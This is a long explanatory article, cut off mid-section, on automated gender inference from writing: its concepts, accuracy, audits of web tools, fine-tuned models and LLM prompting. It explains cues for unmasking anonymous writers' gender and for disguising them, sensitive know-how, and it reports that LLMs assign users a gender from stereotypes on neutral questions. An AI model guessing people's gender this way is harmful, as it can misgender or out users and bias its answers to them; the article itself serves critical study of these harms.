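# Harms of automated gender inference from text: misgendering, surveillance and harassment

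## What gender inference from text is and who uses it

Gender inference from text uses software to guess a person's gender from their writing, such as forum posts, product reviews, blog entries or chat logs. It is a form of author profiling, which estimates an unknown writer's traits (age, gender, native language, sometimes personality) from the text alone. Most gender tools choose between male and female, and some attach a percentage to the answer. Advertisers, social scientists, security companies and forensic linguists have all used these guesses.

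Suppose an analyst at a security company is looking at an anonymous account on a hacking forum. The account holder has written several hundred posts without ever stating a gender. The analyst pastes the posts into an online gender analyser, which labels the writer female with a score of 82%. Fuentes, of the security company Trend Micro, used such a tool in *The Gender-Equal Cybercriminal Underground*. Posts by ten forum members who called themselves women received an average score of 82.4%.

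Nothing so far supports reading the 82% score as the chance that a woman wrote the posts. The tool in the Trend Micro test came from uClassify, a web service for sorting texts into categories, which trained it on 11,000 blogs, half by women and half by men. The score therefore measures, roughly, how much better the posts match the women's blogs than the men's. To turn it into a chance, the analyst would have to assume that forum posts read like blogs, that the tool's percentages are well calibrated, and that women hold about half of the forum's accounts. At least two of these assumptions are probably false for a hacking forum.

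There is also an earlier problem, which is what "female" refers to.

### Identity, perception and record

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, distinguish several concepts that people conflate in everyday speech. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or another gender. Perceived gender is the gender that other people, or a program, take a person to have, and it depends on what the observer can see. In their example, people might take a woman named Alex for a man when they know only her name and for a woman once they meet her. Sex refers to bodily characteristics, but databases usually hold recorded sex, which is what someone entered on a birth certificate or form.

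For most people, gender identity, sex recorded at birth and perceived gender agree. Transgender people have a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at their birth (for cisgender people the two match). Non-binary people have a gender that is not simply man or woman, so a form that offers only those two options does not include them. Anyone's perceived gender can differ from their gender identity and recorded sex.

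For *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 users of X, formerly Twitter, and asked separately about sex, gender identity and gender expression (clothing, behaviour and so on). Of the respondents, 50.0% gave their sex as female, 47.1% said they were women, and 44.7% described their gender expression as feminine. Non-binary was the identity of 3.1% and the expression of 6.0%. When a tool labels someone "female", the label could refer to sex, identity or expression.

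Which of these a program can infer depends largely on its training data, the example texts from which it learns. Each text is labelled with the gender somebody attached to its writer, and the program learns to reproduce those labels. In *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, Larson (2017) examined where well-known studies from 2002 onwards got their labels. Some researchers took them from bloggers' profile settings. Others matched first names against US census data, or read through blogs looking for nicknames and turns of phrase that struck them as male or female. One team found its Twitter users by starting from sororities, fraternities and gendered hygiene products.

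A program trained on profile settings predicts which gender people who write similar text tend to select. This is fairly close to gender identity, as long as the form offered an option that fit, because writers choose the setting themselves. A program trained on researchers' readings of blogs predicts which gender those researchers would have guessed, which is perceived gender. Neither program has access to the writer's body, so each can track recorded sex only as far as recorded sex correlates with style and subject matter.

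Even then the connection is loose. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) describes an online game from 2013 in which thousands of players guessed the sex of Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 of their tweets. One user, a 16-year-old boy, wrote about walking on sunshine and added hearts, and 77% of the 181 players who saw his tweets guessed that he was female. Most of his Twitter contacts were girls, and the researchers suggest that he had picked up their style. Only 46% of the players guessed that a 40-year-old woman who had been joking about the Dutch cabinet was female.

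So the safest answer to the analyst's question is that a text tool estimates perceived gender, or how the writer comes across on the page, and says something about identity only because the two usually go together. (The "biological sex" in the Dutch study has the same weakness. Annotators assigned it by looking at each user's tweets, profile and pages on sites such as Facebook, so it was itself a perception, just one with more to go on.)

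### Recall and precision

Developers build most of these tools in the same way. They gather texts labelled as written by men or women, convert each text into a list of numbers, fit a model that separates the two groups, and test it on texts it was not trained on. In *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues did this with the posts of 19,320 bloggers who had reported their gender. They classified 76.1% of the bloggers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

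One overall percentage leaves out most of what a user of the tool needs to know. The counts below come from the Dutch game. Each Twitter user is assigned the sex that most players chose. The same arithmetic applies when software does the guessing.

| | Recorded as male | Recorded as female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players guessed male | 82 | 16 | 98 |
| Players guessed female | 16 | 86 | 102 |
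| Total | 98 | 102 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that were right. Here it is 82 plus 86 out of 200, or 84%. Recall for a group is the share of its members who get the correct label. For women it is 86 out of 102, also 84%. Precision for a label is the share of people given that label who belong to it. The players called 102 users female and were right about 86 of them, so precision is 84% too. Precision and recall match here only because the players mislabeled as many men as women.

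Now suppose guessers with the same error rates label the 1,000 members of a forum, 100 of whom are women. They will correctly label about 84 of the women, but they will also label about 147 of the 900 men as female. Of the 231 accounts labeled female, 84 belong to women, so precision drops to 36%. The drop is due entirely to the lower base rate, the share of women in the population.

The analyst needs to know the precision on that particular forum, which a score of 82% does not show. A test on accounts that all belong to women, like the ten at Trend Micro, does not show it either, because such a test can measure recall but not precision.

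The table has no column for non-binary writers, and commercial tools generally have no label for them either. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee, 2023) examined three tools that anyone can use online. uClassify's tool returns male or female. Readable's can also return "neutral", and Hacker Factor's has several grades of "weak" and "unknown". None can return "non-binary", so all three have zero recall for non-binary people.

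### Who uses it, and since when

Forensic linguists inferred gender from text without software before researchers automated the task. In 1995, the FBI linguist James Fitzgerald and the sociolinguist Roger Shuy searched the 35,000-word manifesto of the Unabomber, a then unidentified American terrorist, for clues to its author (Kreuz, 2023). Researchers have used machine learning to infer gender since at least 2002, when one team predicted the gender of authors in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. Social platforms use inferred gender to sell advertising and personalise what people see, a practice Twitter announced in October 2012. Security companies were also inferring gender by about 2022, when Trend Micro studied underground forums to estimate how many women take part in them.

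A correct gender inference can be of little use, as in the Unabomber case. According to PBS's *How Language Nerds Solve Crimes*, the linguists noticed dated words such as "broad" and "chick" and thought a woman or a young person was unlikely to have written them. They were right, but the police already had a famous sketch of a male suspect, so the inference about gender added almost nothing. The hints about age and education must have been more useful.

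Roemling and Grieve (2024), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*, describe profiling of this kind as a tool for cases where investigators have no text by a known suspect to compare. They also show how a writer can mislead investigators. Their example is a ransom note that misspells "can" as "kan" but spells harder words correctly, which suggests the writer was pretending to be less educated.

Whether software could take over this work is doubtful. Nini, in *Developing forensic authorship profiling*, argues that the computational methods are too opaque for forensic use and need too much text, and that patterns found in one kind of writing may not hold in a threatening letter. (Nini's own experiment found that some established patterns for gender, age and social class do carry over to such texts, so the objection is less to the patterns than to the methods.)

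Researchers have nonetheless developed the software with all of these customers in mind. Argamon and colleagues mention police with too few or too many suspects and companies that want to know who likes their products. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), the first international competition in the field, listed forensics, security and marketing as its purposes. A university forensic laboratory funded the 300-euro prize, and the data included chat lines from sexual predators. Each entry had to label every author either male or female.

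Unlike the other users of gender inference, platforms have more than writing to work with. Twitter's *Gender targeting for promoted products* (2012) lists profile names and followed accounts as signals, and claims accuracy above 90% based on "a panel of human testers". The testers presumably judged each account by how it looked to them, in which case the figure measures agreement about perceived gender. Twitter also said it excluded users from gender targeting when it could not predict their gender reliably. X now says it bases the gender label on a user's "profile and activity", which could include almost anything.

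Whether anyone acts on the guess about a particular person matters more than the type of user. Dong and Wang use "imputation" only for filling in missing gender data to describe a group, for instance to check whether recruiters treat applicants differently according to perceived gender. Errors still matter there, but researchers can estimate and allow for them, and nobody's treatment depends on a single label. An advertiser who misjudges one person's gender wastes a cosmetics ad, but an investigator who uses gender to narrow a list of suspects, a use that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, may drop the culprit or keep an innocent person.

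The same method can serve both purposes, and it is easy to access because some of these tools are free and run in a web browser. Readable lists Netflix and NASA as clients, but it is mainly a service for scoring how easy a text is to read, so the list is weak evidence that either of them guesses anyone's gender.

### Three objections

Critics make three different complaints about all this, and the evidence behind them is very uneven.

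The most familiar harm is misgendering, which means treating or labelling someone as a gender that is not theirs. A tool does this when it guesses wrong. Jaiswal and colleagues ran three tools on about 1.5 million comments by men and women on Reddit and Tumblr, two social platforms, and found that the tools were right about half the time. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked users how they felt about the labels X had given them. There is much less research on what a wrong label leads to outside the platform, for example in an investigation.

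A correct guess can also be unwanted. Someone who writes under a pseudonym may have good reason to keep their gender private, and exposing a transgender person's gender can out them, disclosing their gender history or identity without consent. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, warns that automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation could do serious harm if police use it in countries with anti-LGBT+ laws. The warning concerns software that analyses names, faces, voices and movement more than software that analyses text.

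The remaining objection is that guessing someone's gender is wrong even when the guess is correct, because it takes away their authority to say what their gender is. Dong and Wang accept this objection and still defend some uses of imputation. Even perfect accuracy could not settle the disagreement, because it is about who gets to decide a person's gender.

These complaints do not all have the same remedy. Jaiswal and colleagues retrained a language model on more inclusive data, and it identified non-binary authors with 90% accuracy. They offer it as a fix for tools that leave non-binary people out. It is a good fix for wrong labels, but the older tools were safer for non-binary people who would rather not be identified.

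## How a program guesses gender from writing

Every program that guesses gender from writing compares the text with patterns it associates with women's and men's writing. The programs differ mainly in where those patterns come from. Sometimes a programmer typed in a short list of words, and sometimes a computer compiled the patterns from thousands of labelled blogs. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is given no description of how women and men write and relies on whatever patterns it absorbed from its training text.

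### Fixed word weights

The early web tools go back to *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, 2002), which inferred writers' gender from formal documents in the British National Corpus with about 80% accuracy. Much of the signal came from words that readers hardly notice. Women used "she", "for", "with" and "not" more often, and men used "the" and "of" more often. Everybody needs such words whatever the subject, so they seemed to be a way to detect the author rather than the topic. But the same techniques separated fiction from non-fiction with about 98% accuracy, which in hindsight suggested that the use of these words also depends heavily on the kind of text.

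The following year, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues reported in *Gender, genre, and writing style in formal written texts* that women and men differed most clearly in how they used pronouns and certain words that modify nouns. Two programmers turned the research into a website, the Gender Genie, in August 2003. Its lists held only 16 "female" and 17 "male" words, according to the blog post *Who Ya Callin' a "girl"?*. Neal Krawetz later copied the Genie's lists and weights into Hacker Factor's *Gender Guesser*, one of the three tools in the audit by Jaiswal and colleagues.

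The procedure is simple enough to do by hand. A user pastes in a text, and a script splits it into words and looks each one up in two lists, one female and one male. Each time a listed word occurs, the script adds that word's fixed weight to the female or male total. It ignores all other words. The script scores the text once as formal writing (stories, articles) and once as informal writing (blogs, chat), so the same text can come out male on one scale and female on the other.

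*Step right up* (2012), a blog post about the tool, shows its output for a Mary Shelley novel as 711 female and 659 male, with the verdict "Weak FEMALE". The output also included the figure 48.1%, which is the male total as a share of both totals (659 out of 1,370), although it looks like a probability.

Hacker Factor recommends giving its tool at least 300 words, and warns that a woman with 20 years in a male-dominated field may write like her co-workers. A "weak" verdict may mean that the author is European, because the weights fit American English. The weights never change, so if the tool gets someone's gender wrong once, it will probably do so again.

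### A classifier trained on labelled blogs

uClassify's Gender Analyzer does away with the hand-made list. Its developers gave a program the 11,000 blogs mentioned earlier and let it find the differences. They originally made it for a site called GenderAnalyzer, according to LibraryThing's *uClassify library mashup* (2008).

The principle is Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability based on evidence. Texifter, a company that built uClassify into its own software, illustrates the rule with two boxes of coloured balls in its introduction to uClassify, *A Classifier for the Masses*. Box A holds 10 red balls out of 20, and box B holds 5 out of 20. If someone draws a red ball from an unmarked box, that box is twice as likely to be A as B. A text classifier uses words instead of balls and categories instead of boxes.

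The textbook chapter *Text classification and Naive Bayes* (2009) covers the usual version of naive Bayes for text, which treats every word as a separate draw. The program starts with the odds that any given writer is a woman. For each word in the text, it multiplies the odds by the word's rate in the women's blogs divided by its rate in the men's. uClassify does not publish its counts, so the numbers here are invented.

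| Word | Uses per 10,000 words, women's blogs | Uses per 10,000 words, men's blogs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| my | 120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| the | 400 | 500 | 0.8 |
| server | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Suppose the anonymous member of the hacking forum posts about a sister's wedding and uses "love" once, "my" twice and "the" once. This example counts only those three words, but a real classifier would use thousands. Half of the training blogs are by women, so the program starts with odds of 1 to 1. It then computes 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.6. Odds of 3.6 to 1 are a probability of 3.6 divided by 4.6, so the program outputs "female, 78%".

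The next day, the same person posts about a crashed machine and uses "my" once, "the" twice and "server" once. The same program computes 1 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.24, which corresponds to a 19% probability of female, so it outputs "male, 81%".

The base rate sets the starting odds. On the earlier example forum, with 100 women among 1,000 members, the odds that a writer is a woman should start at 1 to 9. The final odds for the wedding post are then 3.6 divided by 9, or 0.4, which is a probability of 29%. The label changes from female to male, although the text is the same.

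The arithmetic also tends to give these programs' guesses far too high a probability. Suppose the post about the crash contains "server" four times instead of once. The program multiplies by 0.25 four times and arrives at "male, 99.6%". The formula counts every mention as new evidence, but somebody who has mentioned a server once is very likely to mention it again, so the later mentions add little evidence.

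That may partly explain results like those in The Noisy Channel's *Blog analysis tools not quite ready for prime time* (2008). The blogger tried GenderAnalyzer on three blogs by women, and it labelled all three as written by a man, with scores of 95% (for Taxonomy Watch), 79% and 89%.

Classifiers of this general type are now available off the shelf. Nyckel's *Pretrained text classifier*, trained on a public collection of blogs, returns a label and a confidence score, such as "Female" and 0.92 in its sample output. Nyckel promises that accuracy improves as customers confirm or correct its predictions. That is reasonable for most classifiers, but customers can only correct this one if they already know the writer's gender, in which case they would not need the tool.

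### The same writer on another subject

The flip from 78% female to 81% male depends on invented numbers, but real blogs show a similar pattern. Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, sorted 127 entries from 44 blogs into diary entries, about the blogger's own life, and "filter" entries, about outside events. Women and men each wrote roughly half of each kind. They then counted the words that the Gender Genie and the research behind it treat as female or male.

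Once they had balanced the sample this way, the author's gender had no significant overall effect on either set of words, but the type of entry did. Diaries contained more of the "female" words and filters more of the "male" ones, whoever wrote them. One man's diary entry about lost sleep and a blogging contest had roughly 9% "female" words and 6% "male" ones, largely because "I" and its variants came up 14 times in 194 words. A woman's entry about the war in Iraq had roughly 3% "female" words and 10% "male" ones. When Herring and Paolillo ran 66 entries through the Genie, it guessed the type of entry more accurately than the author's gender.

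When such tools do better than chance, it is probably because women and men don't write about the same things in equal numbers. Earlier work by Herring and colleagues had found that women wrote more of the personal journals and men wrote nearly all of the filter blogs. A classifier that can tell a journal from a political commentary will therefore be right about gender fairly often, as long as the texts it is given follow the same pattern. There is less reason to expect that pattern on a hacking forum, where nearly every post is about software.

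*Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) examines in detail people whose writing doesn't fit the usual pattern for their gender. It draws on 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 American Twitter users, each assigned a gender from their first name using census records. A classifier with a vocabulary of 10,000 words matched the assigned gender for 88.0% of users.

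Bamman and colleagues then balanced the numbers of women and men and had an algorithm sort the users into 20 groups purely by similarity of vocabulary. Most groups leaned strongly towards one gender, but groups that leaned the same way could write quite differently. For example, women overall used fewer dictionary words and more non-standard spellings than men, but the most female group, 90% women, did the opposite. Its most characteristic word was "hubs", for husband, and its members may have been older than average.

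The groups also contained 1,242 men whose vocabulary put them among mostly women, and 1,052 women whose vocabulary put them among mostly men, together about 18% of the balanced sample. These errors weren't random. Bamman and colleagues found that women's Twitter contacts were 58% female on average, but 40% female for the tenth of women whose language the classifier scored as least female. The pattern was similar for men. People seem to write somewhat like the people they talk to, as with the Dutch boy whose contacts were mostly girls.

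A first name is only a proxy for gender. Some of the 2,294 may have been people whose name did not match their gender, and this method would count their writing as unusual when in fact the label was wrong.

### What in a text gives gender away

A text can contain four kinds of evidence about its writer's gender: explicit statements, grammatical gender, topic and style. Some are much easier for the writer to hide or fake than others.

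The plainest clues to a writer's gender are explicit statements. In 2011, Burger, Henderson and colleagues, in *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, built a dataset of about 184,000 Twitter users whose profiles linked to blogs where they had selected a gender. To check these labels, they read 1,000 Twitter profiles and found an obvious cue, such as "mother to 3 boys" or "just a dude", in 150. The cue matched the selected gender in all 136 cases where they could compare the two. They concede that this agreement might only mean that people who misstate their gender do so consistently.

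Names are nearly as direct. In the same experiments, a classifier given only the user's full name was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for one given only the user's tweets. The combined accuracy of 92.0% therefore depends heavily on the name field, and is weaker evidence than it seems that a program can guess gender from writing.

In Bamman and colleagues' study of Twitter users, the word "husband" was associated with women and "wife" with men. A program that has learned this pattern is more likely to label a man as female if he mentions his husband, so it can misgender him because of his sexual orientation.

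Descriptions of a person's body can point to a gender even without a gendered noun. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026), 304 people in the US rated 316 physical attributes, and 53% of the attributes were significantly more strongly associated with one gender than with the others. The raters judged the gender of the people described, not of the authors, but writers also describe themselves.

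All of this is easy to control. A forum member can leave out the husband, or invent one.

In some languages, grammar makes it hard for writers to avoid marking their gender. In Russian, a singular past-tense verb agrees in gender with its subject, so a man writes "ya napisal" for "I wrote" and a woman writes "ya napisala". Anyone who describes what they did yesterday has to pick an ending. English verbs don't mark gender, and a tool that only counts English pronouns would miss these endings.

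In Arabic, the past-tense verb for "I wrote" is the same for everyone, but verbs for "you" change with the gender of the person addressed. "You write" is "taktub" to a man and "taktubin" to a woman in most everyday usage. A program may therefore find evidence of a forum member's gender in other people's replies, which the member can't edit.

Faking the gender signal in Russian takes one letter, but the writer has to remember it every time, and a single slip in several hundred posts may be enough to reveal their gender. Hiding the signal means staying in the present tense or rephrasing, which can itself look odd. In Arabic, the writer has to convince the other members, and if that works, their replies will support the false impression.

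Word-counting tools usually guess gender from topic. In the Twitter data of Burger and colleagues, 55% of users were women, but the share was 75% among users who wrote "hair" and 32% among those whose tweets contained "Googl". A writer's choice of subject therefore affects the guess, usually without the writer intending it. Writers can also choose subjects to mislead the tool, but a member of a hacking forum who hides an interest in servers will have little to post about.

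A program can also use differences in style between people writing about the same subject, such as their emoticons, spelling, punctuation, and balance of pronouns and articles. In the same data, 86% of the users who typed a heart as "<3" were women. Some of these signals are less meaningful than they look. Web links beginning with "http" counted as slightly male, and a quick inspection suggested this was because women more often left off that prefix.

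A writer can quickly stop using heart symbols, but changing the rate of "the" over hundreds of posts is much harder, because few people know how often they use it. The rate does change by accident, though. Hacker Factor warns that heavy copy-editing can alter the result, and that quoted passages reflect the gender of their original writer. A determined writer can also have software rewrite the text. Crude attempts at disguise leave traces of their own, as in the ransom note that spelled "can" as "kan".

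### Fine-tuned language models

A word-counting program ignores word order. "My husband hates her job" and "her husband hates my job" contain the same words, so Gender Guesser and the Bayes calculation above give them the same score. A language model processes words in order and can in principle tell the two sentences apart.

Jaiswal and colleagues started with BERT, a model that had already learned general patterns of English from Wikipedia and a large collection of books. They fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a narrower task, using Reddit comments and Tumblr posts labeled male, female or non-binary. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted the model's internal numbers to bring its output closer to the right label. The researchers set aside 20% of the material for testing. To classify a new comment, the finished model converts the words into a long list of numbers that depends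 on their context, then turns that list into a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score.

BERT's drawback is that nobody can look up why it made a particular guess. The Bayes program has a ratio for every word, so an analyst who sees "server" at 0.25 can object to it, but BERT's millions of internal numbers have no such plain meaning.

A fine-tuned model will use whatever separates the labels, which in this case may not be the writers' gender. Just over 20% of the Reddit comments had a gender label from their writers. Jaiswal and colleagues labelled the rest by the community where the comment appeared, assuming, for example, that only women post in a women's community. In their published examples, the fine-tuned model correctly labels two comments as non-binary, while the three older tools label them female or weakly female. One comment is about which pronouns people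 may use, and the other is about whether a queer community exists. A person would probably guess from the subject as well. It is much less clear that the model would label the same writers correctly in a thread about cooking.

A classifier can also score well partly by recognising individual writers, if the same person's text appears in both the training and test data. Burger and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a user's tweets in either the training set or the test set. Jaiswal and colleagues describe dividing their data by comment rather than by author. On Tumblr, 230 male bloggers supplied about 343,000 posts, nearly 1,500 each, so the model could have learned to recognise some of them unless each blogger's posts were kept together.

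### Asking a large language model

With an LLM, the analyst no longer needs labelled blogs or programming. The analyst writes an instruction such as "read these posts and say whether the author is a man or a woman, with reasons" and pastes the posts below it. The model generates its answer, including the label, piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of all the text so far. In 2023, Jaiswal and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on 1,500 comments from each platform, without giving it worked examples. ChatGPT did only modestly better than the older tools.

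Models have improved a great deal since then, but some of the changes don't depend on accuracy. A single LLM can handle Russian verb endings, Arabic replies and English slang, while a trained classifier needs labelled texts for each language and often for each kind of writing. An LLM can also weigh one revealing remark against a hundred neutral ones, and discount a line that the author is quoting. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the labels, and can include "non-binary" and "can't tell". A chat service may also hold months of a user's conversations, far more text than most forum accounts contain.

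The output also includes an explanation, which makes it more persuasive than a percentage alone. But the explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what produced the label.

### Guessing who asked a question

An LLM can also guess a gender when the text contains no evidence of one. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this with 212 questions on education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", after removing any with names, pronouns or cultural references. They gave each question to 18 LLMs from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the asker's gender, race, income, location and education. The right response was to decline, since the questions were neutral.

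They report exact counts for three of the models.

| Model | Called the asker male | Called the asker female | Share of questions given a gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 157 | 53 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 105 | 64 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 66% |

Most of the models that guessed leaned towards male, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the few exceptions. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. Some small models were more cautious than larger ones, so size didn't explain the difference. The pattern also hardly changed when Panda and colleagues varied the setting that controls how random a model's output is, so chance didn't explain it either.

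The explanations followed familiar stereotypes. For "What should I know before going on a cruise?", the example output labeled the asker female, with the explanation that women like to plan leisure travel in advance. Models associated technical and financial questions with men, and caregiving and household planning with women. They usually gave a reason for the label "female", but often justified "male" by little more than its being statistically common. Several models gave a guess while describing it as speculative.

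The instructions limit what this shows about ordinary use. The prompt listed only "Male" and "Female" under gender and told the model to decide on the best options, so a model that picked one was largely following instructions. The 99% for GPT-4.1 Mini is therefore better read as evidence that the model will guess when asked than as proof that it assigns a gender to everyone who asks about credit scores. GPT-5's refusals are more impressive because the prompt called for a choice.

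A second version of the prompt supports this reading. It told the models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when there were no clear clues, and guesses about gender almost disappeared. Because the prompt added both instructions at once, the experiment can't show which one caused the drop. Either way, the wording of a request to an LLM can determine whether it assigns a person a gender at all.

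Panda and colleagues also looked for signs that a model's unstated guess about a user's gender affects its ordinary answers. They had three models answer each question once with no mention of gender, once as if for a man and once as if for a woman. On average, the plain answer was slightly closer in meaning to the answer for the gender the model had guessed. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini guessed that a user asking about the benefits of mutual funds was a man. Its plain answer and its answer for a man both focused on diversification and professional management, while its answer for a woman included life goals and small regular investments.

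The differences were small, and close to zero for the questions Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed to men. They also have a simpler possible explanation than a hidden guess. A question about caring for a relative may call for a warm, practical answer whoever asks it, and the same wording may lead a model to say "female" when asked to guess the writer's gender. The topic would then produce both the guess and the tone of the answer, without the model inferring the writer's gender as it answers.

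## How often text-based tools are wrong, and about whom

Researchers who build gender classifiers usually report fairly good accuracy. Argamon and colleagues classified 76% of their bloggers correctly, and the classifier that Bamman and colleagues trained on tweets matched the assigned gender of 88% of users. But these researchers tested their classifiers on the same kind of text they had trained them on, while an analyst who runs a forum thread through a free web tool is using it on a different kind of text. Few researchers have measured how much accuracy drops in that situation, and even fewer have counted the errors separately for women, men and non-binary people.

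### Three web tools and 2.7 million comments

The most detailed count comes from the 2023 audit by Jaiswal and colleagues. They collected 660,000 Reddit comments from 12 subreddits (topic-based communities), three for men, two for women and seven for non-binary people. From Tumblr they took 2.05 million posts by 2,588 bloggers who stated a gender or pronouns in their profiles: 1,670 non-binary people, 688 women and 230 men. They then ran uClassify, Readable and Hacker Factor on the texts and compared the results with the recorded genders.

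The table shows results for texts by women and men. The last column is the overall accuracy that Jaiswal and colleagues report, which is the unweighted average of the two recall figures.

| Tool | Site | Recall, women's texts | Recall, men's texts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uClassify | Reddit | 95.1% | 13.4% | 54.2% |
| uClassify | Tumblr | 88.8% | 15.5% | 52.2% |
| Readable | Reddit | 54.7% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
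| Readable | Tumblr | 46.2% | 36.9% | 41.6% |
| Hacker Factor | Reddit | 58.5% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| Hacker Factor | Tumblr | 54.4% | 42.8% | 48.6% |

All the overall figures are close to 50%, although Readable and Hacker Factor both advertise about 70%.

uClassify labelled nearly everything female. On Reddit it got 87 of every 100 men's comments wrong, and its high recall for women is mostly a by-product of that habit. A program that ignored the text and always answered "female" would have an overall score of 50% by this measure, about four points less than uClassify. On Tumblr, women wrote about two thirds of the posts in the comparison, so always answering "female" would have been right 67% of the time. uClassify was right about 65% of the time, so on Tumblr it did slightly worse than a program that never looked at the posts.

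Comparing Readable's 47.8% accuracy on Reddit with a coin toss is a little unfair, because the audit counts a "neutral" answer as an error. The published precision figures imply that Readable answered "neutral" for about 15% of the Reddit comments by women and men. It was right about 57% of the time on the rest, still a poor result for a tool that advertises 70%.

None of the tools can label anyone non-binary, so for non-binary authors Jaiswal and colleagues could only record which wrong answer came out. uClassify labelled over 91% of their texts female on both sites. Readable labelled more than 47% of them female and between 16% and 18% neutral. Hacker Factor split them almost evenly between male and female. (The audit contradicts itself about which way Hacker Factor leaned on which site.)

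uClassify labelled most non-binary authors female, which Jaiswal and colleagues take as a sign that the tools reinforce a belief that non-binary people are effeminate. I expect the training data contains some of that belief, but the evidence here is weak because uClassify labelled almost everyone female. On Reddit, it labelled 87% of men and 95% of women female, and the share for non-binary authors was between the two. On Tumblr, the share was slightly higher for non-binary authors than for women, so there may be a small effect there.

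The audit has three weaknesses that affect how far to trust the numbers.

Most of the Reddit labels come from the subreddit, not from the author. If one in ten people who comment in a men's subreddit is a woman, even a perfect tool would appear to misclassify 10% of the people labelled men. Such labelling errors could easily shift the Reddit figures by several points. But they can't explain uClassify's lopsided results, because the same pattern appears among the Tumblr bloggers, who stated their own gender.

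The texts are also short, averaging 93 words on Reddit and 124 on Tumblr (presumably the lengths are in words), well below the 300 that Hacker Factor recommends. Many people probably use the tool on texts this short, since forum posts and comments seldom reach 300 words, but the test doesn't measure how well the tools handle longer texts.

Finally, the tools and models are old, from Hacker Factor's 2003 word weights to the ChatGPT of early 2023.

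### Moving a model from one site to another

Jaiswal and colleagues' own language model did much better than the three tools, but only on text from the site it was trained on. The model trained on Reddit comments classified 84% of new ones correctly, and the equivalent model for Tumblr reached 67%.

When they tested each model on the other site, the Reddit model classified 37% of the Tumblr posts correctly, and the Tumblr model about 38% of the Reddit comments. Random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so nearly everything the models had learned was specific to one site.

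One result from the swap looks better than the others, possibly because the model used the non-binary label very freely. The Tumblr model recognised 75% of the comments by non-binary people on Reddit, more than it did on Tumblr. But it recognised only about 24% of the women's comments, and by my arithmetic it must have done about as badly on the men's. Using the label too freely would raise recall for non-binary people and lower the label's precision. This is a simpler explanation than the one Jaiswal and colleagues suggest, that Tumblr's subtler examples had taught the model a finer distinction. The audit gives no precision figures for this model, so I can't tell which explanation is right.

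Further training on text from the new platform can restore much of the lost accuracy. Jaiswal and colleagues retrained the Tumblr model on a limited number of Reddit comments. With one comment per gender, it was right 41% of the time. With 5,000 per gender, it reached 77% overall, including 72% for women and men and 90% for non-binary authors. The Reddit model reached only 52% on Tumblr after training on 5,000 examples per gender from that platform.

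Retraining may also have made the model less accurate on Tumblr. In a separate sample of 1,500 Tumblr posts, the retrained model was right 52% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained only on Tumblr. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but a drop this large would mean that each new site needs its own version of the model.

For the analyst on the hacking forum, this means finding 15,000 comments on that forum by people whose gender is already known. Jaiswal and colleagues imagine that platforms could ask users to volunteer this information. That might work for a large social network, but is unlikely to work on a forum where people take care to stay anonymous.

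Accuracy also differs between communities on a single site. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type. Gender was the easiest trait to predict on average, but results varied widely between subreddits. They were surprised that gender was not especially easy to predict in subreddits about feminism. That fits the earlier point about topics, since everyone in such a subreddit writes about the same subject.

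The audit tested ChatGPT on 500 comments per gender from each site, and the results suggest that Reddit was the easier site for any program.

| Recall | Women | Men | Non-binary people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Reddit | 58.4% | 80.8% | 87.8% | 75.7% |
| ChatGPT, Tumblr | 44.6% | 26.2% | 48.2% | 39.7% |

A program with no training on either site did almost twice as well on Reddit as on Tumblr. This is probably because the subject of a post often reveals the writer's gender label in communities organised around gender, whereas Tumblr bloggers write about whatever they like. Most text that people would want to analyse is more like Tumblr posts than posts in a subreddit for non-binary people, so the poorer Tumblr results are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

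### Whole chat histories instead of single comments

A short comment gives a program little evidence, so more text should improve its guesses. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people (456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan). Participants shared their histories for pay through Clickworker, a crowdworking site that recorded only two genders, so the study has 697 men, 360 women and no category for anyone else.

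Zaman and Garimella first had an LLM, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, flag every message with a self-description such as "As a mother" or "I am 25", and they deleted those messages. They then asked the same model to guess each user's gender from the remaining messages, with a short explanation before the answer. The prompt allowed only "Male" or "Female". They started with the first 5% of each history, then added 5% at a time and asked again until the model had all of it.

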